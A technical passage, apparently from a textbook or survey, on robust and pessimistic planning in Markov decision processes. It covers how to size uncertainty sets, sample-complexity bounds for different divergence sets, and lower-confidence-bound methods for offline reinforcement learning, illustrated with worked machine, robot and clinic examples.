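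Their first complaint is that a prior can be arbitrary. Suppose nobody has tested a floor, and the engineers know only that p lies between 1% and 100%. If they treat every value of p in that range as equally likely, the short path is worth 4.95 and the robot goes the long way. They could equally describe the floor by the average number of trips per slip, which lies between 1 and 100. If they treat every value in that range as equally likely, the short path is worth about 9.5 and the robot takes it. Both priors seem to be reasonable ways to express ignorance, yet they lead to opposite decisions. The problem also arises outside toy examples. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* reports that earlier work on multi-model MDPs either assumes that the planner has accurate weights for the models or weights them equally.

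A prior can also be wrong. Data usually correct a bad prior, but only where the agent collects them. A robot whose prior sends it the long way on every trip learns nothing about the wet floor. If the prior gives the true model a probability of zero, no amount of data will raise that probability.

Choosing an uncertainty set takes judgement, as choosing a prior does, so the engineers have to decide which judgement they can defend. If they have records from hundreds of similar floors, they can estimate a prior from them, and ignoring it would sacrifice a lot of performance. If they have only a guess, and a mistake would be hard to undo, a guarantee that doesn't depend on the guess is worth some loss of average performance.

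A planner can also take the worst case over several priors, which is close to what Gilboa and Schmeidler described. Ou and Bi define distributionally robust MDPs this way, with a set of probability distributions over models. For the untested floor, a planner who allows both priors would score the short path at 4.95 and take the long one. Adding priors can lower the score but never raise it, and a set that contains every prior gives the maxmin rule again.

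## How large the uncertainty set should be

Robust planning requires choosing a radius for the uncertainty set. If the radius is too small, the set may leave out the true model, and then the guarantee fails. An overly large one makes the planner guard against environments that the evidence has already ruled out. When the uncertainty comes from limited data, we can use statistics to choose a starting value.

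### A radius from data

Suppose a dataset contains n observed transitions for every state-action pair, and the nominal model uses the observed frequencies. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such frequencies are likely to stray. The observed frequency of any one event exceeds its true probability by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The radius ρ then follows in three steps:

1. The L1 distance between two distributions (the sum of absolute differences) equals twice the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any group of next states. If the distance is above ρ, some group's frequency is too high by more than ρ/2, which for any one group has probability at most e^(−nρ²/2).
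2. S states form 2^S groups, and there are SA state-action pairs. The chance of at least one such error is no more than the sum of the separate chances, SA·2^S·e^(−nρ²/2). Statisticians call this step a union bound.
3. Setting the sum equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives ρ = √((2/n) ln(SA·2^S/δ)).

With 10 states, 5 actions and 95% confidence, the logarithm is 13.8. The radius is about 0.53 with 100 samples per pair and 0.17 with 1,000. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so with six samples or fewer the set contains every possible distribution. With 100 states instead of 10, 100 samples per pair give a radius of 1.25, and reducing it to 0.53 takes about 570 samples per pair. Since there are also ten times as many pairs, the whole dataset has to be about 57 times as large.

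In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) prove that, with probability 1 − δ, sets of this size give a lower bound on the value of every policy at once. In practice the bound can be very low, because small losses at each step add up.

Suppose the machine from earlier sections (1 per step at full speed, γ = 0.98) belongs to an environment with 10 states and 5 actions, where a breakdown is the worst outcome. The engineers have seen 10 breakdowns in 1,000 steps, so the nominal chance of breakdown is 1% and the machine is worth 33.6. With a radius of about 0.17, the worst case moves half that much probability, 8.3 percentage points, from running to breaking down. This raises the chance of breakdown to 9.3% and lowers the value to 9.0. With 100 samples per state-action pair, the robust value would be 3.5.

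At each step, the worst case adds an 8.3% chance of losing a machine worth 9.0, which lowers the expected value by 0.73 after one step of discounting. Under the nominal model, the machine runs for an expected 33.6 discounted steps. Multiplying this loss per step by the number of steps gives 24.6, the whole difference between 33.6 and 9.0.

### When more caution makes things worse

An oversized set can also lead to a worse decision. Suppose a new gentle setting earns 0.8 per step and has a nominal breakdown chance of only 0.1%. Its nominal value is 38.1, well above that of full speed. If both settings get the radius of 0.17, their robust values are 7.8 for the gentle setting and 9.0 for full speed, so the robust planner chooses full speed, which has ten times the nominal breakdown rate. In the worst-case model, the machine soon breaks down at either setting, so running it gently gains little.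 With this formula, the planner needs about 32,500 samples per pair before it prefers the gentle setting.

Early experiments also found harm from extreme pessimism. In 1994 Heger proposed maximizing the worst possible return, however unlikely. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), citing a survey by García and Fernández (2015), reports that Gaskett tested such pessimism in 2003 and found it more harmful than helpful. Gaskett's alternative assumed that at each later step the agent would take the worst action with some probability and the best one otherwise. A designer could adjust that probability to set a level of pessimism between the extremes. Gaskett's result is evidence against extreme pessimism but helps little in choosing among moderate radii.

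### Where the excess comes from

Ten breakdowns in 1,000 steps do not support a breakdown rate as high as 9.3%. Hoeffding's inequality allows that rate because it gives the same margin of error whatever the event's probability, although the observed frequency of a rare event varies much less than that of an event with probability one half. The L1 radius also has to cover all 1,024 groups of next states, although only the probability of breakdown matters here. The table compares the L1 bound with exact binomial bounds on that probability.

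| How the engineers bound the chance of breakdown | Highest chance | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency, with no allowance for error | 1.0% | 33.6 |
| Exact 95% bound on this one probability | 1.7% | 27.3 |
| Exact bound, with δ shared among 50 pairs | 2.4% | 23.0 |
| L1 radius from Hoeffding's inequality | 9.3% | 9.0 |

The radius can be smaller if the engineers know how the states rank by value. Petrik and Russell show that only S groups of states then need to be considered, instead of 2^S. With 100 samples per pair, this reduces the radius from 0.53 to 0.43 for 10 states, and from 1.25 to 0.53 for 100 states. They also expected Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, to help, but it made little difference in experiments by Behzadian and colleagues.

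The union bound over state-action pairs explains the gap between the second and third rows of the table. To be 95% sure about all 50 pairs, the engineers have to be 99.9% sure about each.

Rectangularity adds to the excess because it allows the worst distribution at every pair at once, as with the drone's two deliveries, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. Suppose a route passes through ten pairs and the estimated value of each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. With 95% confidence, the true total is no more than 5.2 below its estimate. A planner that bounds each pair at 99.5% and puts all ten at their limits allows for a shortfall of 25.8. The union bound multiplies the allowance by 1.6 and the rectangular product multiplies it by 3.2.

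The last source of excess size is the requirement that the set contain the true model. The forecast is safe as long as the robust value is no higher than the true value of the chosen policy, and a set can meet that condition without containing the true model. Petrik and Russell point out that a confidence region gives a guarantee for every policy and every value function at once, while the planner uses only one of each. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that, when data are plentiful, a region that contains the true model with 95% confidence must in some direction be at least 2.5 times as wide as necessary with 10 possible next states, and 6.7 times with 100.

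### Bayesian credible regions

Petrik and Russell replace the inequality with a calculation from the planner's updated beliefs. For each state-action pair, the planner:

1. draws many transition distributions from the beliefs, 1,000 in their experiments;
2. takes the average of the draws as the nominal distribution;
3. measures the L1 distance from each draw to that average;
4. sets the radius so that at most a share δ/(SA) of the draws lie outside it.

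The resulting set is a Bayesian credible region. It avoids the loose inequality and can use prior knowledge, such as which transitions are impossible. But it keeps the union bound, the rectangular product and the requirement that the set contain the true model. The union bound also makes the region harder to calculate, because with 200 states and 2 actions, only one draw in 8,000 may fall outside it.

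A second method, RSVF, does not require the uncertainty set to contain the true model. It first solves the robust problem to get a value function. For each state-action pair, it then finds a level that the true expected next-state value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA), and builds the smallest set containing a distribution whose expected value is at or below that level. If the set has to account for only one value function, a single pessimistic distribution is enough and the radius is zero. The new sets can change the solution, so the method adds the new value function to its list and repeats. This process may never converge, in which case the planner can fall back on credible regions for the pairs whose sets still lack a low enough distribution for the latest value function.

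Petrik and Russell compared the methods on one action with five possible next states, worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets. A 95% guarantee permits the forecast to be too high 5% of the time. The forecasts from Hoeffding sets and credible regions were never too high, so both kinds of set were wider than they needed to be. RSVF's forecasts were too high 5% of the time, as intended. On two complete MDPs, a swimmer facing a current and a population-control problem, RSVF still gave the tightest bounds, but none of the robust methods gave a forecast that was too high. Even RSVF was therefore too cautious there, and they suggest moving beyond L1 sets and rectangularity.

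### Fitting the shape to the values

Later work kept the true model in the set but changed the set's shape. The span of a set is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next-state values that it allows. Behzadian and colleagues prove that the robust guarantee falls short of the best percentile guarantee by at most the largest span divided by 1 − γ, or 50 times that span when γ = 0.98. A set can therefore be large without weakening the guarantee much, provided its shape keeps the span small.

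*Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) narrows the set by giving each next state a weight w(s′) and requiring Σ w(s′)|p(s′) − q(s′)| ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. For L1 sets, the weight is proportional to the distance between the state's value and the midpoint of the values. If the next-state values are 10, 6 and 0, the midpoint is 5 and the weights are in the ratio 5:1:5. An error in the probability of the middle state uses up a fifth as much of the radius as the same error at either extreme. Because reweighting can push the true model out of the set, the planner has to recompute the radius afterwards.

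They tested the idea with 100 samples per state-action pair. These are the returns that L1 credible regions guaranteed at 95% confidence:

| Problem | Equal weights | Value-based weights |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 2,278 | 21,591 |
| Population control | −107,348 | −7,552 |
| Inventory | 295 | 419 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 23.9 | 26.4 |

Behzadian and colleagues later measured how far the guarantee fell below the best return in the nominal model on five problems. With Bayesian sets, value-based weights cut this loss by a factor of 2.8 on average (geometric mean). The gain was smallest on the inventory problem, where the loss fell from 97% to 90% of the nominal return, and largest on the pole problem, where it fell from 77% to 12%. With sets from concentration inequalities, the weights cut the loss by a factor of 1.6, but most of that gain came from one machine-replacement problem,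 and for L1 sets the loss hardly changed on three of the five problems. That version also needs separate data for choosing the weights and the radius.

*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* does not use an explicit uncertainty set. Like Song and colleagues' method, it uses a low quantile of the planner's beliefs at each step. On an inventory problem at 95% confidence, it earned 458, compared with 454 for weighted credible regions, 370 for unweighted ones and 0 for Hoeffding sets, which is what a shop would earn by never ordering stock. On a small population problem, its advantage over the weighted regions was larger, with a cost of 3,102 compared with 5,290. The method still needs a union bound over states, and it ignores links between errors in different states. When the required confidence was 70%, a planner that blended average and tail performance did better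 on two of the problems.

### Calibrating with held-out data

Engineers can also solve the problem with several radii and keep the one whose policy performs best on held-out data. This is simple, but it selects for average performance and gives no guarantee. Trying many radii on the same held-out data also brings back the optimizer's curse.

*A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) applies a related idea to agents that train one neural network to act and another, the critic, to estimate values. The agent penalizes its value estimates by subtracting a multiple of the critic's uncertainty. Like the radius of an uncertainty set, this multiple is adjusted on transitions kept out of training, because adjusting it on the training data would risk overfitting.

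Conformal prediction uses held-out data to choose a radius that will contain the next error with a guaranteed probability. For example, engineers can measure how far the model's prediction was from the outcome in 99 calibration cases and use the 95th smallest error as the radius. The next error is then within the radius with probability at least 95%, whatever the model and the distribution of errors. The guarantee requires only that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely.

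Calibration suits agents that plan with neural networks. These agents never see the same state twice, so the formula based on visit counts is useless for them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates the radius of a KL ball around a learned model's predictions. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates an ellipsoid around each predicted next state and keeps the planner within the region that the calibration data cover.

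A 95% guarantee for each step is weak over a whole run. If the steps were independent, all 50 errors in a 50-step run would stay within the radius only 8% of the time. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* therefore also calibrates on whole trajectories. Another problem is that a new policy visits different states from the policy that produced the calibration data, so its errors may not be exchangeable with the calibration errors. *Pixels to Proofs* tries to reduce this problem by collecting calibration runs from varied starting points and goals, but the guarantee still assumes exchangeability.

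Decision-focused methods choose the set for its effect on the decision. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) derives the best prediction sets for someone who acts on the worst case, and uses them in place of sets built from an arbitrary measure of error. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) learns a set shape that suits the decision, then uses calibration data to restore the coverage guarantee. Both share the aim of value-based weights, but the second concerns one-off decisions, where the choice of set does not affect which states come next.

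### When deployment differs from training

So far, the data have come from the environment where the agent will work. Suppose instead that the engineers collect data on a clean test bench, where the machine breaks down 1% of the time, but will use it in a dusty factory, where the rate is 3%. Running it at full speed in the factory is worth 20.2. With 1,000 bench samples per pair, the uncertainty set contains the factory's breakdown rate, but only because the formula for the radius is loose. After about 17,300 samples, the set no longer contains that rate. With a million, the L1 radius shrinks to 0.005 and the robust value rises to 30.9, so the supposed guarantee is more than 50% above the machine's actual value in the factory.

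More bench data reduce sampling error but provide no information about the dust. For L1 sets, the allowances for sampling error and dust add. If the estimate is within 0.17 of the bench and the factory is within 0.04 of the bench, the estimate is within 0.21 of the factory. Only the 0.17 shrinks with more bench data, and a confidence level computed from those data cannot justify the 0.04. Zhang, Zain and colleagues make a similar distinction in offline reinforcement learning with what they call a double-pessimism principle.

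Records from other sites can help determine how large the uncertainty set should be. Suppose engineers have measured the difference between bench and factory at 19 earlier sites. If the new site is exchangeable with those, its difference exceeds the largest of the 19 with probability at most 1 in 20. The sample size here is the number of sites, so a million steps at one factory count as one observation. The engineers also have to measure each difference accurately.

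Without such records, the engineers can use physical limits, such as the range of loads and temperatures in which the machine will run, and work out how each affects breakdowns. They use the same judgement to choose the ranges over which they vary a simulator. They can also run a short trial on site. If the machine runs for 300 steps without breaking down, they can rule out a breakdown rate above 1% per step with 95% confidence, as long as conditions stay the same. But the machine may break down during the trial.

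They can also start from the return they need and ask how much error the plan can withstand. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) puts this approach and the usual choice of a reliability level on a common scale. Suppose the machine has to be worth at least 25. Full speed meets that target until the breakdown rate passes 2.0%, and the new gentle setting until it passes 1.2%. If dust adds the same amount to both rates, each plan can withstand an increase of about one percentage point. If dust multiplies the rates, full speed can withstand only a doubling, while gentle running can withstand a twelvefold increase. The engineers then need to find out how dust causes breakdowns, which they can't learn by choosing a radius.

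## How much data robust learning needs

After choosing a radius, engineers still have to estimate the nominal model at the centre of the uncertainty set. The sample complexity of a method is the number of observed transitions it needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best possible. Most results assume a generative model, a simulator that engineers can query as often as they like for a random next state from any state and action. The method uses the observed frequencies as the nominal model and then runs robust value iteration.

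A sample complexity theorem takes the uncertainty set as given, so it does not address whether the set contains the environment where the agent will work, such as the dusty factory. It usually assumes that the engineers know the set's shape and radius, that nature chooses separately at each state-action pair, and that the samples come from the model at the set's true centre. The rates are for the hardest problems of a given size, so a particular problem may need much less data.

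In an ordinary MDP with S states, A actions, discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, learning a policy whose return is within ε of the best takes about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples. This rate and those below leave out constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, and getting within 1 of the best takes about a million samples per state-action pair.

The cubic dependence on the horizon comes from the way errors add up. Let H be the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), N the number of samples per state-action pair, and D the difference between the highest and lowest state values. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that one-step errors accumulate to roughly H√(D/N). Setting this equal to the target error ε gives N = H²D/ε². In an ordinary MDP, D can be as large as H, which gives H³/ε².

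### Why total variation sets need less

With a total variation set, D cannot exceed about 1/ρ, because nature can always move a share ρ of the probability to the worst state. The highest value is therefore at most 1 + γ[(1−ρ)V_max + ρV_min]. Rearranging gives D ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1−ρ)), so with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, D is at most 9.2 instead of 100. The rate becomes

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{1/ρ, 1/(1−γ)}

which is about a tenth of the ordinary rate for these numbers. When ρ is below 1 − γ, the two rates are the same.

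Shi and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. For radii above 1 − γ, they compare two environments that differ only in which of two actions is more likely to lead to a rewarding state. Both probabilities are close to ρ, and a difference of about (1−γ)ρε between them is enough for the wrong action to lower the value by more than ε. Telling apart two probabilities near ρ that differ by Δ takes about ρ/Δ² samples, so telling these two environments apart takes about 1/((1−γ)²ρε²).

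The saving depends on holding ε fixed. The robust values span about 10 instead of 100, so an error of 1 matters more. If the engineers want errors below 1% of each span, they need ε = 0.1 for the robust problem and ε = 1 for the ordinary one. The robust problem then takes ten times as many samples.

### Why chi-squared and KL sets can need more

For chi-squared sets, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound of SA(1+ρ)/((1−γ)⁴ε²) on the number of samples needed. When ρ is near 1, every method needs at least SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples in the worst case, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times the ordinary rate. The size of the set does not explain this increase, because a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1 fits inside a total variation ball of radius 0.16 but requires more data in the hardest problems.

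This is partly because nature cannot use transitions with nominal probability zero. A rewarding state that the agent never leaves keeps its full value of 100, so D need not shrink. The worst case also depends on the variance of the next-state values, so the method has to estimate that too.

A chi-squared ball can magnify errors in the estimated model. If the machine's nominal chance of breakdown is 1%, the worst case within a chi-squared radius of 0.1 is 4.1%. If the nominal chance is 2%, the worst case is 6.4%. An error of one percentage point in the estimate therefore moves the worst case by 2.3 points. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 adds 10 points in both cases, so the same error moves the worst case by one point.

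KL sets are even more sensitive to rare transitions, because nature can multiply their probability many times. But a transition with probability 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples, in which case the estimated set leaves it out. The amount of data needed therefore depends on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the nominal model.

Wang and colleagues prove bounds that, together with earlier work, cover every KL radius. For radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/p_min), the problem needs at least the ordinary rate multiplied by

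max{ 1, ρe^ρ/(1−γ), ρ²(1−γ)/p_min }

For radii up to 1, their method needs at most the ordinary rate multiplied by about

1 + min{ e^(ρ/p_min), √ρ/p_min, 1/p_min } + √ρ/(1−γ)

The upper bound returns to the ordinary rate only when the radius is below both p_min and (1−γ)², which is 0.0001 at γ = 0.99.

The table gives the bounds as multiples of the ordinary rate, for γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1.

| Uncertainty set | Lower bound | Upper bound |
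|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 7 | 110 |
| KL, p_min = 0.01 | 11 | 64 |
| KL, p_min = 0.000001 | 100 | 316,000 |

Because the bounds leave out constants, only the large differences matter. The gap in the last row may come from the proofs rather than the problem. Later proofs removed a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99, from early upper bounds for KL sets.

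Once the KL radius reaches log(1/p_min), where caution is at its maximum, the sample requirement becomes SA/p_min, regardless of ε. The agent then only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are, so the most pessimistic plan can be among those that need the least data to learn. With p_min = 0.01, 10 states and 5 actions, about 920 samples per state-action pair are enough to see every possible transition with 95% probability.

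### Long-run averages

Some agents run indefinitely and maximize their average reward per step, so no discount factor limits the horizon. The data requirement depends instead on the bias span, the total extra reward an agent collects by starting in the best state instead of the worst. Suppose the machine has a 1% chance per step of breaking down and, once broken, a 10% chance per step of returning to work. It works 91% of the time, and its bias span is 9.1.

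*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) established the rate for total variation sets, with matching upper and lower bounds. If H₀ is the bias span of the nominal problem, the best robust average is at most ρH₀ below the best nominal average. The machine example reaches this limit. With ρ = 0.05, the chance of breakdown can rise to 6% and the chance of repair can fall to 5%. The machine then works only 45% of the time, a fall of 0.45, which equals ρH₀ = 0.05 × 9.1.

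If ε is larger than ρH₀, the planner can ignore the uncertainty set and still be within ε of the best robust policy. The rate is then SA × min{H₀, H_ρ}/ε², where H_ρ is the bias span of the robust problem. For smaller ε, it rises to

SA × ( min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρH_ρ² ) / ε²

If both spans are 100 and ρ = 0.05, this is six times the ordinary rate.

In the discounted problem, by contrast, total variation sets never needed more data than the ordinary problem. The results differ because Yang and colleagues allow the radius to be smaller than ρ at some state-action pairs. If the radius is ρ everywhere, nature can send the agent to the worst state from anywhere, so the robust span H_ρ is at most 1/ρ, or 20 when ρ = 0.05. This bound makes the extra term ρH_ρ² no larger than H_ρ.

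Yang and colleagues assume that, under every policy and every model in the set, the agent eventually settles into the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, assume only weak communication, which in effect lets the agent recover from early mistakes. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the nominal model doesn't have to meet this condition. For KL sets it does, and the radius must be small enough that every model in the set keeps all the nominal transitions.

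Their method needs at most SA × H_ρ²/(p_min²ε²) samples to find a good policy, and at most p_min times that many to estimate only the best robust average. For the machine, with p_min = 0.01, the policy bound is about 60,000 times the rate from Yang and colleagues. Because this is an upper bound, the true requirement may be much lower.

### Adding a safety limit

Suppose a robot makes two stops. The first is randomly either a delivery, which earns one unit of reward, or an inspection, which earns one unit of safety. The robot chooses the second. Its designers require at least one unit of safety on average in the worst case. If the robot remembers its first stop, it can always earn one unit of each by choosing the other kind for its second.

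A robot without memory has to choose an inspection with a fixed probability. If nature can shift the 50% chance at the first stop by five points in either direction, the robot has to choose an inspection 55% of the time to meet the safety requirement. A shift in the other direction reduces the reward, so the robot can count on only 0.9 units.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, use a problem with this structure to show that policies based only on the current state can be suboptimal, even with rectangular sets. Their method expands the state to include the amount of safety still required. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, it needs at most about SAH⁵/ε² samples from a generative model and may miss the safety requirement by up to ε.

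### Two layers of pessimism for fixed data

Engineers with a fixed dataset cannot collect more samples where they need them. Shi and colleagues show that if the data include every state-action pair, 1/μ_min replaces SA in their rates, where μ_min is the rarest pair's share of the data. With 50 pairs in equal shares, both quantities are 50. If the rarest pair supplies only 0.1% of the data, 1/μ_min is 1,000 and the requirement rises twentyfold.

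Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, manage with less coverage by being pessimistic about two kinds of error:

1. They collect all the nominal models that fit the data well enough.
2. Around each one, they place an uncertainty set for possible differences between the environment that produced the data and the one where the agent will work.
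3. They choose the policy with the highest return under the worst model in any of these sets.

In the factory example, step 1 covers the 0.17 for sampling error, which shrinks with more data, and step 2 covers the 0.04 for dust, which does not.

The data only have to cover the states and actions that the best robust policy would visit, under the nominal model and the perturbed models around it. If the data contain little information about some other action, many models remain possible and the action's worst case is low, so the method does not favour it. The learned policy's shortfall from the best robust policy shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Blanchet and colleagues extend the result to some problems with very many states, including some that use neural networks.

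This coverage condition can still be hard to meet. A perturbed model may take the agent to states it rarely or never reaches in the original environment, and data from that environment will then contain little information about them.

### When interaction cannot teach the worst case

An agent that collects its own data by acting in a training environment faces the same problem. Suppose a robot trains on a dry floor where it never falls, and then has to work on floors where it may fall with probability 0.1 per step. It has two ways of getting up. One works 90% of the time and the other 20%, but the robot cannot learn which is which during training because it never falls there.

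Suppose the task lasts three steps, the robot starts upright, and it earns 1 for each step it is upright. If nature can also lower each success rate by 0.1, the robust value is 2.79 with the better way of getting up and 2.72 with the worse one. A robot that guesses which way is better loses an average of 0.035 compared with one that knows, however long it trains.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* uses a problem of this form to prove that, in some environments, every learning method has a total shortfall in robust value of at least order ρHK, where K is the number of training runs and H is the number of steps in each. The shortfall per run therefore doesn't shrink with more training. Making falls possible but extremely rare does not help, because the robot would need an enormous number of runs to see one. Dong and colleagues claimed in 2022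 that learning succeeds if the learner can reach every state in the training environment, but this paper identifies an error in their proof.

With a generative model, the engineers can start the simulator with the robot lying on the floor. For learning without one, the paper assumes that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds if a fall permanently ends the task, but it can also hold in problems without permanent failure.

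Under this assumption, the worst case for a total variation set is (1−ρ) times the CVaR, which is the average next-state value over the worst 1−ρ of the nominal probability. This calculation uses only outcomes that can occur in training. In the earlier example, the values are 10, 6 and 0, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and ρ = 0.1. The average over the worst 90% is 8, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 7.2, as before.

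The paper's method plans pessimistically but explores optimistically, adding a bonus to the robust value of actions it has rarely tried and then taking the action with the highest total. It needs about min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA/ε² runs, so it keeps the reduction in data that total variation sets bring when learning with a generative model.

In an inventory application, the paper satisfies the assumption by treating any backlog of orders above a set limit as a permanent failure. Treating every fall as the end of the task would do the same for the robot. The problem then becomes learnable, but only because it no longer matters which way of getting up works.

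## The pessimism principle for learning from fixed data

A clinic has to choose between two treatments using only past records. The old treatment helped 70% of 1,000 patients, and the new one helped both patients who tried it. A clinic that compared only these success rates would switch to the new treatment, even though a treatment that works half the time has a 25% chance of helping two patients out of two.

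The pessimism principle tells the clinic to compare lower confidence bounds instead of averages. Each treatment's score is its average minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of trials N grows. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the penalty

b = √( ln(K/δ) / (2N) )

where K is the number of options. With probability at least 1 − δ, no option is worth less than its score. With K = 2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.04 for the old treatment and 0.96 for the new one. The scores are 0.66 and 0.04, so the clinic keeps the old treatment. It would switch only if the new one had helped at least 16 patients out of 16.

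### The central inequality

Let J(π) be the true value of policy π, L(π) its lower bound, and π̂ the policy with the highest lower bound. Suppose the lower bounds are all valid. For any comparison policy π:

1. J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π̂), because L(π̂) is at most J(π̂).
2. J(π) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π), because no policy has a higher lower bound than π̂.
3. J(π) − L(π) ≤ 2b(π), if the estimate of π's value is too low by at most its penalty b(π).

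The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the agent underestimated the comparison policy. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) believe this inequality was already folklore but could not find an earlier paper that states it.

The right-hand side does not depend on how well the data cover the other policies. Compared with the old treatment, the clinic loses at most 0.09. If the records also listed 998 treatments that hardly anyone had tried, K would be 1,000 and the limit would rise only to 0.14. A greedy clinic, which picks the treatment with the highest average, has no such protection against the optimizer's curse. With 999 poorly tested treatments, it is very likely to choose one whose average was high by luck.

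The greedy rule can choose the wrong option however much data there is on the better one. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider two options worth 1 and 0, with noise of variance 1. If the data contain only one trial of the worse option, the greedy rule loses at least 0.075 on average, no matter how many trials of the better option they contain.

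As the number of steps grows, covering every policy soon becomes impossible. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the example of a tree in which each sequence of actions leads somewhere different. With two actions and 20 steps there are about a million paths, so at least one path gets no more than a millionth of the data. A pessimistic agent needs good data on only one good path. If the data miss the best path, the inequality still applies to the best path they cover.

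But if the new treatment really works every time, the clinic gives up 0.3 per patient by being pessimistic, and it will never find out because it collects no more data.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the rule to tasks with many steps by subtracting a penalty in every Bellman update. For a discounted MDP with nonnegative rewards, the update is

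V(s) = maxₐ max{ 0, r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − b(s, a) }

where P̂ is the model estimated from the data. The penalty b(s, a) has to be at least as large as the likely error in the estimated update. If V is too low at the next states, it is then also too low at the current one, so the final V is a lower bound on what the chosen policy really earns. A poorly covered action also lowers the value of the states that lead to it, which steers the agent away early.

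The loss against a comparison policy π is at most

2 Σₜ γᵗ E_π[ b(sₜ, aₜ) ]

which is twice the total penalty that π would meet along its own path. Jin and colleagues divide an agent's loss into two main parts. One comes from irrelevant policies that look good by chance, and pessimism removes it. The other comes from missing information about the best policy, and no method can remove it.

Suppose the machine from earlier sections, with γ = 0.98, has run at full speed for 100,000 recorded steps and broken down in 1% of them. It also has an economy setting, which earns 0.8 per step and has run for 100 steps without a breakdown. An ordinary planner values full speed at 33.6 and economy at 40, so it chooses economy. If the true chance of breakdown in economy is 2% per step, economy is worth only 20.2, and 100 steps would still pass without a breakdown 13% of the time.

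The result under pessimism depends on the penalty. A Hoeffding penalty uses only the number of visits and the largest possible return, which is 50 here. A Bernstein penalty has one term for the observed variance of the next-state values and another that shrinks faster, like 1/N. The table uses standard versions of both at 95% confidence, without the extra allowance needed because V comes from the same data.

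| Method | Full speed | One economy step, then full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding penalty | 26.5 | 20.1 |
| Bernstein penalty | 32.4 | 27.5 |

Both penalties lead to the right choice, but the Bernstein penalty gives up much less of full speed's value.

### Pessimistic Q-learning

An agent can also apply the penalty without estimating a model. Q-learning keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action and adjusts it after each recorded transition. The pessimistic version starts all its estimates at 0 and then updates

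Q(s, a) ← (1 − ηₙ)Q(s, a) + ηₙ [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) − bₙ ]

where n counts the records of this state-action pair so far. The penalty bₙ shrinks like 1/√n. The step size ηₙ also shrinks, but slowly enough to give more weight to recent updates, which rely on better estimates of V. The agent raises V(s) when the best Q(s, a) exceeds it and never lowers it.

The method saves memory because the agent does not store a table of transition probabilities, but it needs more data. With a Hoeffding penalty, the known bound exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², or 10,000 at γ = 0.99. A Bernstein penalty reduces this factor to 100 when the target error is small. Chen and colleagues report that techniques for reducing variance can remove the remaining factor, but only once the dataset is very large.

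### How coverage sets the amount of data

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, measure the quality of a dataset by how well it covers the best policy:

C* = max over (s, a) of d*(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Here d*(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends on a state-action pair, and d_data(s, a) is that pair's share of the data. C* equals 1 if the data come from the best policy and is larger otherwise. If half the records come from an expert who acts optimally and the rest from anyone, C* is at most 2. In the clinic, C* is 1.002 if the old treatment is best and 501 if the new one is.

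C* can be very large even when the data include every action, and pessimism cannot compensate for this. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices in a row between two actions, and the data come from someone who chose at random. On average, only one run in 1,024 gets all ten right, so C* is 1,024 at the last step.

The table gives the rates that Rashidinejad and her co-authors proved for N samples and S states, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees which of the S states it is in before it acts, but its action does not affect the next state.

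| Problem | Loss under pessimism | Lower limit for any method |
|---|---|---|
| One decision, C* ≥ 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| One decision, C* < 2 | √(C*/N) | Shrinks exponentially with N |
| Contextual bandit, S ≥ 2 | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C*−1)/N) + S/N |
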